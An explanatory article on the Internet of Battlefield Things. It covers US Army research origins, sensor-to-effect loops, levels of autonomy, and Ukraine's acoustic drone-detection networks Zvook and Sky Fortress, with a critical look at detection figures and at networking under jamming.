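# The Internet of Battlefield Things: networked sensors, soldier-worn devices and support robots in war

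## What the Internet of Battlefield Things is

The Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) is a military network of sensors, devices, robots, weapons and people that exchange data and partly organise themselves. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced the idea in the mid-2010s, by analogy with the civilian Internet of Things, which connects everyday objects such as lamps and thermostats so that they can exchange data. Some writers call it the "Internet of Battle Things".

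In a simple network of this kind, a microphone on a pole picks up the noise of an engine. A small computer next to it compares the noise with stored recordings, finds that it resembles a drone's, and sends a short radio message. Other microphones a few kilometres away send similar messages. Software at a command post combines them, estimates where the drone is and which way it is flying, and puts an alert on the tablet of a gun crew along its route. The crew searches that part of the sky and decides whether to fire.

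Every device in this chain is a node, meaning anything on the network that senses, computes, relays or acts. The command post performs data fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is there and where. One microphone is not enough to make that estimate, because a quiet drone nearby and a loud one far away can produce much the same signal. The computer beside the microphone does edge processing, which means analysing data on or near the device that collected it, so that less has to travel by radio. Uncompressed sound at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample takes up 256,000 bits every second, whereas an alert with a time, a place and a type of drone fits into a few hundred bits, and the node sends it only when there is something to report.

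### Origin of the term

Armed forces were linking sensors to weapons long before the term "Internet of Battlefield Things" (IoBT) existed. During the Vietnam War, US forces dropped sensors along supply routes in Laos in Operation Igloo White, and in the 1990s the Pentagon announced plans for "network-centric" warfare. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems noted in its account of the US research programme that armed forces already connect ships, planes, soldiers and bases. The IoBT adds far more devices, many of them small and cheap, and the expectation that they will do much of the organising without people.

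The Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) was one of six topics at meetings that the US Army Research Laboratory held between November 2015 and January 2016 to develop a long-term vision for army science. Kott, Swami and West (2016) summarised the discussion of 9 and 10 November 2015 in *The Internet of Battle Things*, published in the magazine *Computer*. All three worked for army research bodies but wrote in their own names. They described a battlefield full of "things", some intelligent and some barely so, that would be "sensing, communicating, acting, and collaborating with each other and human warfighters". These things include sensors, munitions, weapons, vehicles, robots and devices that soldiers wear. They also counted people as crucial and highly influential elements of the network. They thought that the IoBT was in some ways already becoming real in 2016 and would probably dominate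 warfare 20 to 30 years later.

### Three problems

Kott and colleagues built their research agenda around three problems: managing the network, making its information useful to people, and surviving an enemy who is already inside it.

The network would be hard to manage because it would contain so many devices of so many kinds. A future army brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, might have several orders of magnitude more nodes than anything in use in 2016. Nobody could configure them all by hand during a battle, so the network would have to find devices, share out radio channels and repair itself almost without human help. Many of the devices would come from commercial manufacturers with no common standard. In a city the force might also use civilian devices, and the network would have to learn during the operation how these behave. Distance would add to the difficulty. The three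 researchers expected that a consumer's data would one day cross only a few metres by radio before reaching a fibre cable, while a soldier's data would have to cross at least a few kilometres. If the enemy brought down most of the network, they wanted the rest to provide at least a "get me home" capability, enough to carry on in a limited way.

Kott and colleagues expected human attention to limit the usefulness of the information before radio capacity did. A soldier under fire cannot respond to reports from every device, and acting on bad information can turn out worse than having none. They proposed a hierarchy of software "concierges" that filter and combine data at each level and pass on only what matters. They acknowledged that each layer makes it harder to get back to the original data. The software also needs criteria for what matters. Planning and rehearsal before a mission can supply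 some of these, and the system would have to learn the rest.

The enemy can destroy devices, jam their radio links, cut off their power, listen in or plant malicious software. Kott and colleagues considered attacks on soldiers' judgement perhaps the most important. Even a false suspicion that the enemy controls part of the network would make soldiers use it less well. A large network has some protection, because its owner can discard a suspect device and carry on with the others, and because it is hard to fool many different kinds of sensor consistently. But if the network relies on software that learns what is normal, the enemy can repeat a harmless pattern until the software accepts it, then hide an attack inside the pattern.

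Two conjectures from the 2015 meeting often illustrate the scale of the Internet of Battlefield Things. The participants suggested that a million things per square kilometre, or one per square metre, was a reasonable target "for exploration". That count includes the civilian devices of a very large city. They also conjectured that software would have to reduce the data by a factor of 10 to the 15th (the article prints "10E15") before it reached a person. That would shrink a petabyte, or a thousand one-terabyte hard drives, to a single byte, so the figure only makes sense as a comparison between everything the devices record and the few facts that one soldier needs.

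Neither figure came with a calculation. In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Kott (2018) repeated the first as a reasonable "expectation", supporting it only with the remark that one apartment building can contain thousands of connected things.

### The research alliance

In 2017 the Army Research Laboratory set up the Alliance for IoBT Research on Evolving Intelligent Goal-driven Networks (IoBT REIGN) to work on these problems. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign leads the alliance of universities and research institutes. IoBT REIGN announced $25 million for the first five years of a programme that could last ten.

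The alliance started from a tension in American military thinking, described on IoBT REIGN's *Research* page. Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander states what a unit should achieve and leaves the unit to work out how. The "third offset strategy", a US plan of the 2010s to stay ahead of rivals through technology, called for units with fewer people and more sensors, algorithms and machines. Together, these ideas imply that machines must act on a commander's intent, and that the commander needs good reasons to trust them to do so. The alliance set out to develop the science for this.

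In practice the work has been more modest and concrete. Applequist (2022), in *IoBT REIGN Alliance receives 5-year extension worth up to $25.5M*, described three lines of research: running calculations on small devices with little computing power, keeping the system working under attack, and running AI in the field without a link to a distant data centre. One result is compressive offloading, which the U.S. Army's *New method accelerates AI decision making* presents as a way to get complex sensor data to the right processor. A small device does extra computing to shrink its data before sending it to a more powerful machine, which saves more time on the radio link than the shrinking takes. The researchers won a best paper award for the method in 2020 at SenSys, a leading conference on networked sensing.

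Applequist also reported that the alliance had made various computations more efficient "by orders of magnitude" in five years. This is the lead university's own account, and Applequist named no test. Tarek Abdelzaher, the computer scientist who leads the alliance, told her that future battlefields would have hundreds, thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of devices working together. He said it was still unclear whether methods that work at small scale would work with that many devices. Even his upper figure is far below a million per square kilometre.

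The 2022 extension covers another five years, which would take the alliance to about 2027. IoBT REIGN's site for members lists a research plan for years eight and nine, with a kick-off meeting in October 2024 and another meeting in March 2025. Its public site, which has a 2026 copyright notice, still names ten member institutions. Neither site gives the current funding status.

### From sensor to effect in seven stages

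Soldiers use the word "effect" for the result of an action, which may be a strike, but may also be jamming, a warning or a deception. Russell, Abdelzaher and Suri (2019), in *Multi-Domain Effects and the Internet of Battlefield Things*, introduced a decision process that they called the "MDO Effect Loop". MDO stands for multi-domain operations, the US Army's term for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. With the drone from the opening example, such a sensor-to-effect loop breaks down into seven stages:

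1. Detection. The sound at a microphone crosses a threshold, and the node reports that something is there. A low threshold produces more false alarms and a high one misses more drones.
2. Identification. Software or a person works out what the thing is, for instance a drone and not a motorcycle.
3. Location and tracking. Readings from several nodes give a position, and a series of positions gives a speed and a direction.
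4. Aggregation. Software places this track beside all the others. If two groups of microphones have reported the same drone, it has to recognise this and count one drone.
5. Decision. A commander or a crew chooses a response, which can be to do nothing. In some systems software makes the choice within limits that people have set.
6. Action. A gun fires, a jammer transmits or a siren sounds.
7. Assessment. Sensors and people check what happened. If the engine noise stops, the drone may have crashed, or it may simply have flown out of range, and in that case the loop has to go round again.

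Each stage takes time, and the delays add up. IoBT REIGN's *Edge Efficiency* page lists the combined delay of all the algorithms as a key challenge and a reason to process data close to the sensor. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres every second, so a ten-second lag would direct the crew to a point 500 metres behind it, unless the software predicts the drone's path. Abdelzaher told Applequist in an interview that whoever has the shorter decision cycle wins, but this holds only if the information is right. If there is a mistake at the identification stage, a faster loop brings the crew to the wrong decision sooner. Kott and his co-authors had this danger in mind when they warned that information can do more harm than good.

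### Remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

People can do more or less of the loop themselves. Under remote control, a person steers a machine continuously over a data link. Under supervised autonomy, the machine does a task by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full autonomy, it does the task with nobody watching, or with nobody able to intervene.

These terms apply to a task, not to a whole machine. A ground robot with a machine gun may move autonomously, following a route and steering around ditches by itself, but fire only when a soldier watching through its camera presses a switch. A tank with an active protection system is driven by its crew, but the system can detect an incoming rocket and fire at it without waiting for them, because a human would react too late. How autonomously a machine performs a task can also change during a mission. When jamming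 cuts the data link, a robot under remote control either stops or continues by itself.

Kott expected devices with different degrees of autonomy to operate side by side, from ground sensors that run entirely by themselves to systems under tight control, with each device changing mode as the situation required. He allowed for autonomous defensive systems but wrote that munitions would stay under human control, assuming that the warring parties respected a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He added that nobody could predict what other countries would decide. He also thought that direct control of intelligent machines would become impossible or shrink to a decision on whether to take one specific destructive action. In the second case, a person still approves the strike but relies on machines for nearly everything they know about the target.

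### CJADC2 and the plans of other countries

The IoBT is a research idea that grew out of the army. The US Department of Defense has a much broader plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in a single network ("combined" refers to allies). *Connected combat*, published in Military Embedded Systems in October 2025, gives the example of a missile attack. An army radar detects the missiles, and its operators spend minutes radioing the information to navy ships and air force interceptors. Under CJADC2, all of them would see the same picture within seconds. The magazine still described this level of integration as the end goal.

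CJADC2 mostly concerns large systems such as ships, radars and aircraft, while the IoBT extends down to individual microphones and devices on soldiers' wrists. CJADC2 could carry data from the IoBT, and the two share difficulties. The suppliers quoted by Military Embedded Systems expect that links at the front will often fail, that every new connection will give attackers another way in, and that commanders will receive more data than a room full of people could read. These are roughly the three problems of 2016, but the suppliers sell products to solve them and so have a reason to stress both the problems and the remedies.

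China's armed forces have a similar picture of future war. In August 2026, their newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published *跟着院士学科技｜战场一张网 万物可“智联”* (roughly, "One network for the battlefield, everything intelligently linked"; Li, Liu and Jia, 2026). The article presents the views of Yin Hao, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences. Yin describes a network that joins sensors, command posts, weapons, crewed and uncrewed vehicles and individual soldiers. Terminals register themselves when a unit deploys, and if some nodes fail, the remaining ones reroute the data. The network can also group weapons from different units into a temporary strike force. Yin acknowledges that there is too little computing power near the front, that an enemy can poison the training data, and that nobody can trace how the algorithms reach their decisions. The article describes a vision and reports no test results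 or units in the field.

Multi-Domain Integration, the UK's concept for making its forces act together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, is closer to CJADC2 than to a network of small devices. A consortium led by RAND Europe studied for the British Ministry of Defence whether Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were developing anything like it, and the ministry drew on the results for a concept note published in November 2020. The narrower term "Internet of Battlefield Things" has spread mainly among researchers, for example in *The internet of battle things* (Kufakunesu, Myburgh and De Freitas, 2025), a South African survey of the communication problems.

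### What exists in 2026

Many parts of the Internet of Battlefield Things are in use. In 2018 Kott already pointed to unattended ground sensors, drones, and missiles that need no guidance after launch. Ukraine runs a network of microphones that detects drones much as in the opening example, and its troops use ground robots at the front. Commercial software links systems from different manufacturers on some US Navy ships, according to the supplier's account in Military Embedded Systems.

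Most larger combinations are still being tested. Lockheed Martin, for example, connects older and newer equipment, including the F-35 fighter, the HIMARS rocket launcher and satellites, in its "CJADC2 Interoperability Factory". Connections that work at a contractor's site must still be shown to work under jamming.

The complete network, with huge numbers of devices that find each other, organise themselves and carry out a commander's intent, exists only on paper. Many of the proposals for sharing such a network between allies also exist only on paper. *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions* (2025), for example, proposes an architecture in which allied forces would manage a common network using digital twins, which are running software copies of real equipment. Kott wanted software agents that would live on each device and look for enemy malware without human help,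 and he wrote that nothing of the kind existed yet. He also judged that the AI of the time was far from ready for the battlefield. Those judgements are now eight years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The shortage of computing power close to the fighting has persisted, however, and Yin still counted it among the main obstacles in August 2026.

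## Detecting and locating targets with many cheap sensors

A sensor picks up one physical trace of a target, such as its sound, heat or radio signals. A target that doesn't leave that trace goes undetected no matter how many sensors of that kind an army deploys, so an Internet of Battlefield Things usually combines several kinds.

### What each kind picks up and misses

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, which gives the distance and speed of an object at long range, by day or night. It cannot detect anything below the horizon or behind a hill. Over flat ground, an antenna 10 metres up can reach a drone flying at 2,000 metres from about 200 kilometres away, but one flying at 100 metres from only about 55 kilometres. Small drones also return a weak echo, which is easily lost among the echoes from the ground. The enemy can also locate a radar by its transmissions and fire at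 it.

Infrared cameras detect heat, so they work in the dark. They do worse in hot surroundings, according to a comparison of sensor types in *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026). Fog or low cloud also blocks their view.

Radio-frequency sensors pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. In *EchoHawk*, Shulman (2026) notes that these sensors fail against drones that fly autonomously and transmit little. They also fail against drones that a pilot steers through a long fibre-optic cable. Both sides use such drones in Ukraine.

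Seismic sensors detect ground vibrations from footsteps and vehicles. US aircraft dropped them, along with other types of sensor, over Laos during the Vietnam War. They are small and easy to hide, but their range depends heavily on the soil, and they are of little use against aircraft. An aircraft, a soldier or a ground robot also has to place them near the enemy's route.

Microphones detect noisy targets even in the dark or behind trees. A drone built from materials that reflect less radar still has a noisy engine and propeller. A microphone emits no signal that would reveal it, although its node transmits briefly when it sends an alert. Microphones have a short range, wind and other noise interfere with them, and sound travels slowly.

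The main attraction of these sensors is their price. According to Charter 97's repost of a 2024 article from *The Economist*, a radar that can detect a smallish drone 5 kilometres away can cost $500,000, as much as a thousand Ukrainian listening stations at about $500 each.

### From a sound to an alert

The pitch of a propeller's hum depends on how fast it turns and how many blades it has. A two-bladed propeller turning 3,300 times a minute produces a tone of 110 hertz (110 vibrations a second), along with tones at 220, 330 and so on. The software looks for this series of evenly spaced tones. The sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and the air absorbs high tones more than low ones. At long range only the lowest tones are left, and Shulman warns that lorries and generators produce these too.

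Zvook, a Ukrainian project named after the word for "sound", uses stations that turn this hum into an alert. At each station, a curved dish half a metre across concentrates the sound on a microphone. Software cuts the recording into nine-second clips and converts each clip into an image showing how loud each pitch was at each moment. A neural network trained on clips labelled by people then scores the image for each category of sound. For Zvook's microphones on towers, the categories are drones, jets, helicopters, propeller aircraft and background noise (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026, *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*). If the score for a threat is high enough, the station sends an alert to Delta, a command program of the Ukrainian army, and attaches the clip so that a person can listen and judge.

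The Zvook team has moved the computing closer to the microphone over time. In late 2022, its members told Ekonomichna Pravda in the interview *Hear and destroy* that stations amplified the sound and sent it to several processing nodes. By mid-2024, a computer beside the microphone processed the sound.

Some devices save power by running a simple test before the neural network. Wang and colleagues built such a device to detect elephant poachers' gunshots. It filters out sound below 300 hertz, measures loudness in slices of about a millisecond, and runs the neural network only if the loudness suddenly jumps. It also discards echoes that arrive within about 20 milliseconds. The same settings would work poorly for drones, because a drone gets louder gradually and its lowest tones are below 300 hertz.

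The training data causes more trouble than the hardware. Zvook's engineers began with recordings from the internet, mostly phone videos of missiles passing close by. Distant missiles sound different, and at first the system was right only about half the time. The engineers needed four months to collect enough recordings of real overflights. The system also mistook mooing cows for missiles, which took a month to correct because the team could find few recordings of cows.

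### Misses and false alarms

A station's detection threshold is the score at which it raises the alarm. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed drones but more false alarms, such as those set off by passing lorries. Better software or a better microphone can reduce both kinds of error, but with the same equipment, adjusting the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

Shulman measured this trade-off on one-second recordings. When he set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a drone caused a false alarm, a neural network detected 93.8% of the recordings with a drone, and an older type of classifier detected 72.3%. When he allowed false alarms on 10% of the recordings without a drone, the neural network detected 97.5% and the older classifier 92.4%.

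A false alarm rate of 1% here means 1% per reading. A microphone that delivers one reading a second delivers 86,400 a day, so at that rate it would raise 864 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a day would require a rate of one in 86,400 readings. Shulman's test sounds were everyday noises and speech, so the false alarm rate might be lower in a quiet field and higher near a busy road.

Shulman also found that test results look too good when researchers cut a long recording into short clips and divide the clips at random between training and testing, which is a common shortcut. The software is then tested on sounds almost identical to those it learned from. When he kept all the clips from one recording in the same set, the older classifier's detection rate at 5% false alarms fell from 93.7% to 87.5%.

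### False alarms from 10,000 sensors

If 10,000 sensors each raised one false alarm a day, the command post would get about seven a minute, and gun crews would soon stop reacting.

Suppose the software passes on an alert only when three particular neighbours all report within the same minute. A sensor that raises one false alarm a day has a 1 in 1,440 chance of raising one in a given minute. If the sensors err independently, the chance that all three do so in a given minute is (1/1,440)³, or about 1 in 3 billion. Over a day, the chance is about 1 in 2 million for each trio. A network with 10,000 trios, for example each sensor with its two nearest neighbours, would produce about 0.005 false alerts a day, or one every seven months.

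The groups of three sensors have to be chosen beforehand. If alarms from any three sensors in the country could set off an alert, the average of seven false alarms a minute would set one off almost every minute.

Requiring all three sensors to agree also makes the network miss more drones. If each sensor detects a passing drone 90% of the time, all three detect it only 73% of the time. The software could accept two reports out of three, which would raise detection to 97%, but the network would produce about 20 false alerts a day.

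All this assumes that the sensors err independently, but outdoors they often do not. A clap of thunder reaches three neighbouring microphones within seconds, and a gust front blows across all of them. A passing lorry sets them off one after another, and an enemy could do the same with recorded engine noise. Suppose that just one false alarm in a thousand has a cause that sets off the whole trio. Each trio then produces a false alert every thousand days, so 10,000 trios produce ten a day, about 2,000 times the earlier figure.

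A different kind of sensor, such as an infrared camera, helps more against false alarms from thunder than extra microphones, which pick up the thunder too. Comparing when the sound reaches each microphone also helps. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes a minute to cover the 3 kilometres between two microphones, whereas thunder takes about nine seconds.

### Locating a sound by its arrival times

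Timing can also show where a sound came from. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if microphone A picks up a bang one second before microphone B, the source must be 340 metres closer to A. If the microphones are 3 kilometres apart, the source could be on the line between them, 1,330 metres from A and 1,670 metres from B, or off to one side, 2,000 metres from A and 2,340 metres from B. The possible positions form a curve called a hyperbola.

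A third microphone gives a second time difference and therefore a second hyperbola, and the source lies where the two curves cross. Sometimes they cross twice, and a fourth microphone can show which crossing is the source. Finding a drone's height also takes at least four microphones.

The result depends on accurate clocks, since an error of a tenth of a second shifts the path difference by 34 metres. It also depends on the speed of sound, which changes with temperature. Wang and colleagues calculate that speed in metres a second as 331 plus 0.606 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. This gives 340 at 15 degrees but 325 at minus 10, so software that assumed 15 degrees on a night at minus 10 would have the speed wrong by nearly 5%.

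Nodes often set their clocks by satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. Wang and colleagues avoid this by mounting six microphones on one platform with a shared clock. Differences in when the sound reaches each microphone give its direction, and the directions from two or more platforms cross at the source. In field tests with a loudspeaker in place of a gun, the average error stayed below about 6.5 metres over an area of 25,000 square metres, and below 15 metres over an area nearly twice that size.

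The larger of these areas would fit into a square 225 metres wide. In 2024 Zvook was working on a set of four microphones that would give the direction to within about 5 degrees. The resulting error in position grows with distance, and at 5 kilometres it would be about 440 metres to either side.

The arrival of a drone's sound is also harder to time than a gunshot's, because the hum has no sharp beginning. Software has to shift one recording against another until the two match. If the microphones are kilometres apart, at least one has to transmit its recording, or a compressed version of it, which uses some of the radio capacity that edge processing was supposed to save. A dense network can instead track the drone less precisely, by following which stations report it and in what order.

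Even a perfectly calculated position is out of date if it is based on sound. Sound takes ten seconds to travel 3.4 kilometres, and in that time a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 500 metres. If processing takes another 12 seconds, the drone will be 1.1 kilometres from the position on the screen. Predicting its path makes up for the delay only while the drone flies straight.

### Sky Fortress and Zvook

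Ukraine has two large networks of this kind, Zvook and Sky Fortress, and writers often confuse them. Davis (2024), in the US Army journal article *Mobility Matters*, treated Sky Fortress as a new name for Zvook. *The Economist* described them as separate organisations, as did *Sky Fortress*, a 2025 article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Zvook's engineers were still publishing under that name in 2026. Figures for one network therefore do not apply to the other.

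Sky Fortress is much larger. Petrov reported in *Ukraine conflict* that its representatives told a London conference they began installing thousands of sensors near the front in the winter of 2022. Each was a flat box about 30 centimetres square containing an ordinary Android phone, which recorded continuously and used the mobile network. The developers later replaced the phones with their own electronics. The data goes to Virazh, Ukraine's air defence command system, and crews with machine guns on pickup trucks receive the drone's route on a tablet.

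Three more sources help trace the growth of the two networks. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors' voices to detecting missiles* (2022) described Zvook in its first year. Fiorenza's *Russian Shahed loitering munitions fight escalating 'sword and shield' battle* reported a June 2025 talk by the physicist Alexey Boyarski. The most recent source is Kaszeta's *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026).

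| Date | Network | Sensors or stations | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Zvook | 40 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Mid-2024 | Zvook | about 270 | *The Economist* |
| July 2024 | Sky Fortress | about 9,500 | US General James Hecker |
| June 2025 | Sky Fortress | 14,000 | Boyarski |
| November 2026 | Sky Fortress | "allegedly" 14,000 to 15,000 | Kaszeta |

In 2025 an anonymous Sky Fortress engineer told UNITED24 Media that NATO had committed money for another 15,000 sensors, partly to replace old ones. Kaszeta's figure is hardly higher than the 2025 figure. Either the new sensors have mostly replaced old ones, or they have not arrived, or nobody has published a newer count.

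Cost estimates also vary. Hecker gave $400 to $500 per sensor, and UNITED24 Media gave $400 to $1,000. Altman and Rogoway (2024) used Hecker's figure to calculate a total below $5 million in *Ukraine's Acoustic Drone Detection Network Eyed By U.S.* Tom Goffus, a senior NATO official, spoke of "less than 50 million euros" for the whole country, according to Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*. His figure may include data links, servers and maintenance, but he gave no breakdown. Both totals are small for a national air defence system.

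Goffus also said that the network covers all of Ukraine up to a height of 1,000 metres. Ukraine controls about 480,000 square kilometres, so 14,000 sensors spread evenly would be nearly 6 kilometres apart. If each could detect a drone from 5 kilometres away, the range *The Economist* gives for Zvook's stations, a drone would be within range of just over two sensors on average. That is enough to detect it, but often too few to locate it using three microphones. The real network is presumably denser along the usual routes and thinner elsewhere.

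The best-known claim for Sky Fortress concerns a raid in the spring of 2024. Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, told reporters in July that Ukraine had shot down all but four of 84 drones. Altman and Rogoway wrote that the network had detected about 84 drones. Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* gives 84 as the number Russia sent and reports that the system "helped" troops shoot them down. If 84 is the number detected, others may have slipped through unnoticed. Neither version shows how many of the 80 the crews would have shot down without the microphones, using radar and their own eyes.

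Later accounts add no second source. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026) comes from the NATO command that organises aid for Ukraine, but it lists press articles as its sources and states that its writers used AI tools for research, drafting or editing. It also says that full coverage of the country would take about 12,500 sensors, fewer than the 14,000 it counts as already in place.

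UNITED24 Media reported a more modest figure in 2025, saying that Ukraine tracked 20% of the targets entering its airspace by sound alone. If this is right, the microphones filled a real gap in coverage, but most tracking still relied at least partly on other sensors.

### Zvook's 12 seconds and 1.6%

According to the 2024 article in *The Economist*, Zvook's detections typically appeared in Delta in less than 12 seconds, and its false alarms ran at about 1.6%. The second figure came from Maryan Sulym, the air defence sergeant who runs Zvook. The article does not specify what the 1.6% is a percentage of.

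If the 1.6% false-alarm rate is a share of alerts, then 16 alerts in 1,000 were wrong, which would be excellent. If it is a share of the nine-second clips that contain no target, each station would raise about 150 false alarms a day, because it records 9,600 clips a day, and 270 stations would raise more than 40,000. Sulym also said that crews in areas with Zvook stations often switch on their radar only after an alert. They would be unlikely to do that if the alerts were nearly always wrong, so he probably meant a share of alerts. Even then, the figure depends on how many drones Russia sends, because every alert on a night without an attack is false.

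Other claims about accuracy are weaker still. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2022 that Zvook's creators said they had reduced missed targets to zero. Davis listed that article among his sources but wrote that the system had a "zero percent false positive rate", which refers to false alarms, not missed targets. Neither figure means much without the other, because a station could avoid false alarms by never raising the alarm, or avoid missing targets by always raising it. To confirm that the system missed nothing, the team would also have needed a complete list of everything that flew past.

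The most careful published numbers come from Zvook's own engineers and cover the small drones at the front, not the large Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against cities. Vilhurin and colleagues tested their software on recordings from combat zones, made in a different season and at different places from the training data, and raised its F1 score from 55.4% to 78.6%. The F1 score combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of drone clips that the software finds. If the two shares were equal, 78.6% would mean that about one alert in five was false and about one drone clip in five was missed. About half of the test clips from the frontline microphones contained a drone. Drones are much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

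Military demonstrations have been encouraging but have produced few figures. Hecker said that tests at Ramstein Air Base in Germany and at a range in Romania "proved" that Sky Fortress works. Representatives of 11 NATO countries watched another demonstration in 2024, and its organiser, the head of a group that campaigns for missile defence, was enthusiastic. Some had doubted that acoustic detection would work. Missy Cummings, a former US fighter pilot who has studied it, told *The Economist* that many had wanted to believe in the method but that so far it had not worked.

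Sky Fortress is probably useful against loud, low-flying drones, given the generals' enthusiasm and its steady expansion. Its detection and false alarm rates remain unknown outside the programme.

### Weather, height, speed and small drones

Wind is the most common problem. It makes a low rumble in the microphone that masks an engine's lowest tones, which carry furthest. It also bends sound, so a station picks up less sound from a drone downwind of it. A spokesman for Ukraine's air force told RBC-Ukraine that Russia takes the weather into account when it plans drone routes, although he did not mention microphones.

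Russia has also started flying its drones higher. Boyarski said that Shaheds at first flew low, like cruise missiles, and moved above 2,000 metres once Ukraine had the sensors and cheap guns to deal with them. The air force told the Kyiv Independent in May 2025 that drones at that height are easier for radar to detect but out of reach of machine guns. Microphones lose little range at 2,000 metres, but the gun crews they alert can no longer hit the target. A station with a range of 5 kilometres still covers a circle with a radius of 4.6 kilometres at that height, if wind and air layers do not interfere. Hecker thought that the method could work up to about 3,000 metres.

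Faster drones cut the warning time. The Kyiv Independent reported on a Ukrainian team whose radar picked up a Shahed at 477 kilometres an hour, or about 130 metres a second. Suppose a single acoustic station has a range of 5 kilometres and a processing delay of 12 seconds. Allowing for the time the sound takes to reach the station, a drone approaching at 50 metres a second would be about 73 seconds away when the alert came out, and one at 477 kilometres an hour would be 11 seconds away. A chain of stations along the route can give a warning much earlier, but a faster drone will have flown further from each position by the time it is reported.

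Small battery-powered drones are much quieter than Shaheds, so Zvook sells a separate sensor for them. Its stated range is 150 to 450 metres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. At best, it covers less than a hundredth of the area of a station with a range of 5 kilometres. Cheap microphones can therefore detect Shaheds across a whole country, but small drones only around a trench, a command post or a stretch of road. They do pick up drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, though, which radio sensors miss.

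### Trials abroad in 2026

Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence announced on 2 October 2026 that it was deploying a pilot version of Sky Fortress. The month before, Italian jets had shot down a drone that entered from Belarus, the first ever shot down over Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026). The contract, signed that summer, covers sensor data processing, libraries of sound and radio signatures, and training. The pilot version uses both sound and radio signals, which are prone to errors with different causes.

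Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026) reports that the commander of Lithuania's armed forces had earlier blamed delays on bureaucracy and the need to adapt the Ukrainian system to American equipment. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the trial will assess how well the system detects and identifies low-flying drones. No results are public yet. They could be more informative than Ukraine's wartime figures, because in a trial the army can fly its own drones on known routes and count how many the system misses. During long quiet periods, it could also count how many false alarms each sensor raises in a day. Software trained in one place often does worse in another, so the trial will also show how well the software trained in Ukraine handles Lithuanian roads, forests and weather.

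Companies elsewhere are working on similar sensors. Arcani, a British start-up, told Janes (2026) in April that it expected to test a portable microphone system in Ukraine to supplement Zvook. A Czech firm offers a sensor for €150 and wants to protect power grids first. Most acoustic systems reach only 300 to 500 metres in good conditions, and much less in wind, rain or a noisy city, according to The Next Web's *A Czech AI startup says it can detect drones by sound*.

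## Moving and combining the data when radio links are jammed

When a microphone or camera detects something, its report has to reach people who can act on it. In a city, the report could travel through phone masts and cables. Farooq and Zhu (2018), in *On the Secure and Reconfigurable Multi-Layer Network Design for Critical Information Dissemination*, point out that a battlefield may have neither, so devices have to pass data directly to one another by radio. The enemy can interrupt these links by jamming, which means transmitting radio noise to block communication or satellite navigation.

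### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a camera beside a road films an armoured vehicle. A processor in the camera keeps only the frames that show the vehicle. A radio sends these to a nearby node, which relays them through other nodes to a command post. Software there combines them with other reports, and the vehicle appears as a symbol on the commander's map.

In a mesh network, nodes pass on each other's messages and find new routes when one fails. Each node regularly transmits a short signal to show its neighbours that it is there. When nodes move, the information from these signals soon goes out of date. A vehicle that relayed messages a minute ago may now be behind a ridge, and the others have to find another route. The faster the nodes move, the more radio capacity they use to keep track of each other.

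Analysing video to filter it drains batteries, and so does relaying messages. Nodes close to the command post pass on messages from the other nodes, so their batteries run out first. The sensors behind them may then have no route to the command post, even with plenty of power left.

A jammer has to drown out a message at the receiver, so its success depends on how strong each signal is when it arrives. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. A jammer with 100 times the power of a soldier's radio can therefore match the radio's signal strength at the receiver from ten times as far away. A relay that halves the length of each hop makes the message arrive four times as strong. Radios can also jump between frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power across many frequencies or guess the next one.

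Farooq and Zhu modelled a network of this kind in which devices are scattered at random, vehicles carry two radios and soldiers carry one. If there are λ devices per square kilometre and a radio reaches r kilometres, a device has λπr² neighbours on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−λπr²). With 20 devices per square kilometre and a range of 300 metres, a device has 5.7 neighbours on average and almost always has at least one. If jamming halves the range, the average drops to 1.4, and about one device in four has no neighbours.

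Farooq and Zhu modelled the spread of a message as an epidemic. Each device that has the message can pass it to its neighbours, and attacks lower the chance that it gets through. A commander could use their equations to work out how many devices to deploy and how far the radios should reach. The model leaves out hills and buildings, which can block radio links between devices that are close together.

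Reports reach the command post late, twice or not at all. A late report gives an out-of-date position. Duplicates make a position seem more accurate than it is. If one sensor locates a vehicle to within 50 metres, a second independent sensor of the same quality reduces the error to about 35 metres. But if a mesh delivers one report by two routes and the software treats the copies as reports from two sensors, it will calculate an error of about 35 metres when the true figure is still 50. *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions* acknowledges that allies' reports also differ in format, accuracy and reliability, which makes their pooled data harder to combine.

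On the map, an area with a broken radio link can look the same as one where nothing is happening. A vehicle's symbol stays at its last reported position, and an area without working sensors shows no enemy. The software can fade old symbols and mark areas that have stopped reporting, but only if nodes send regular status messages. Sending these messages uses power and gives the enemy a signal to locate.

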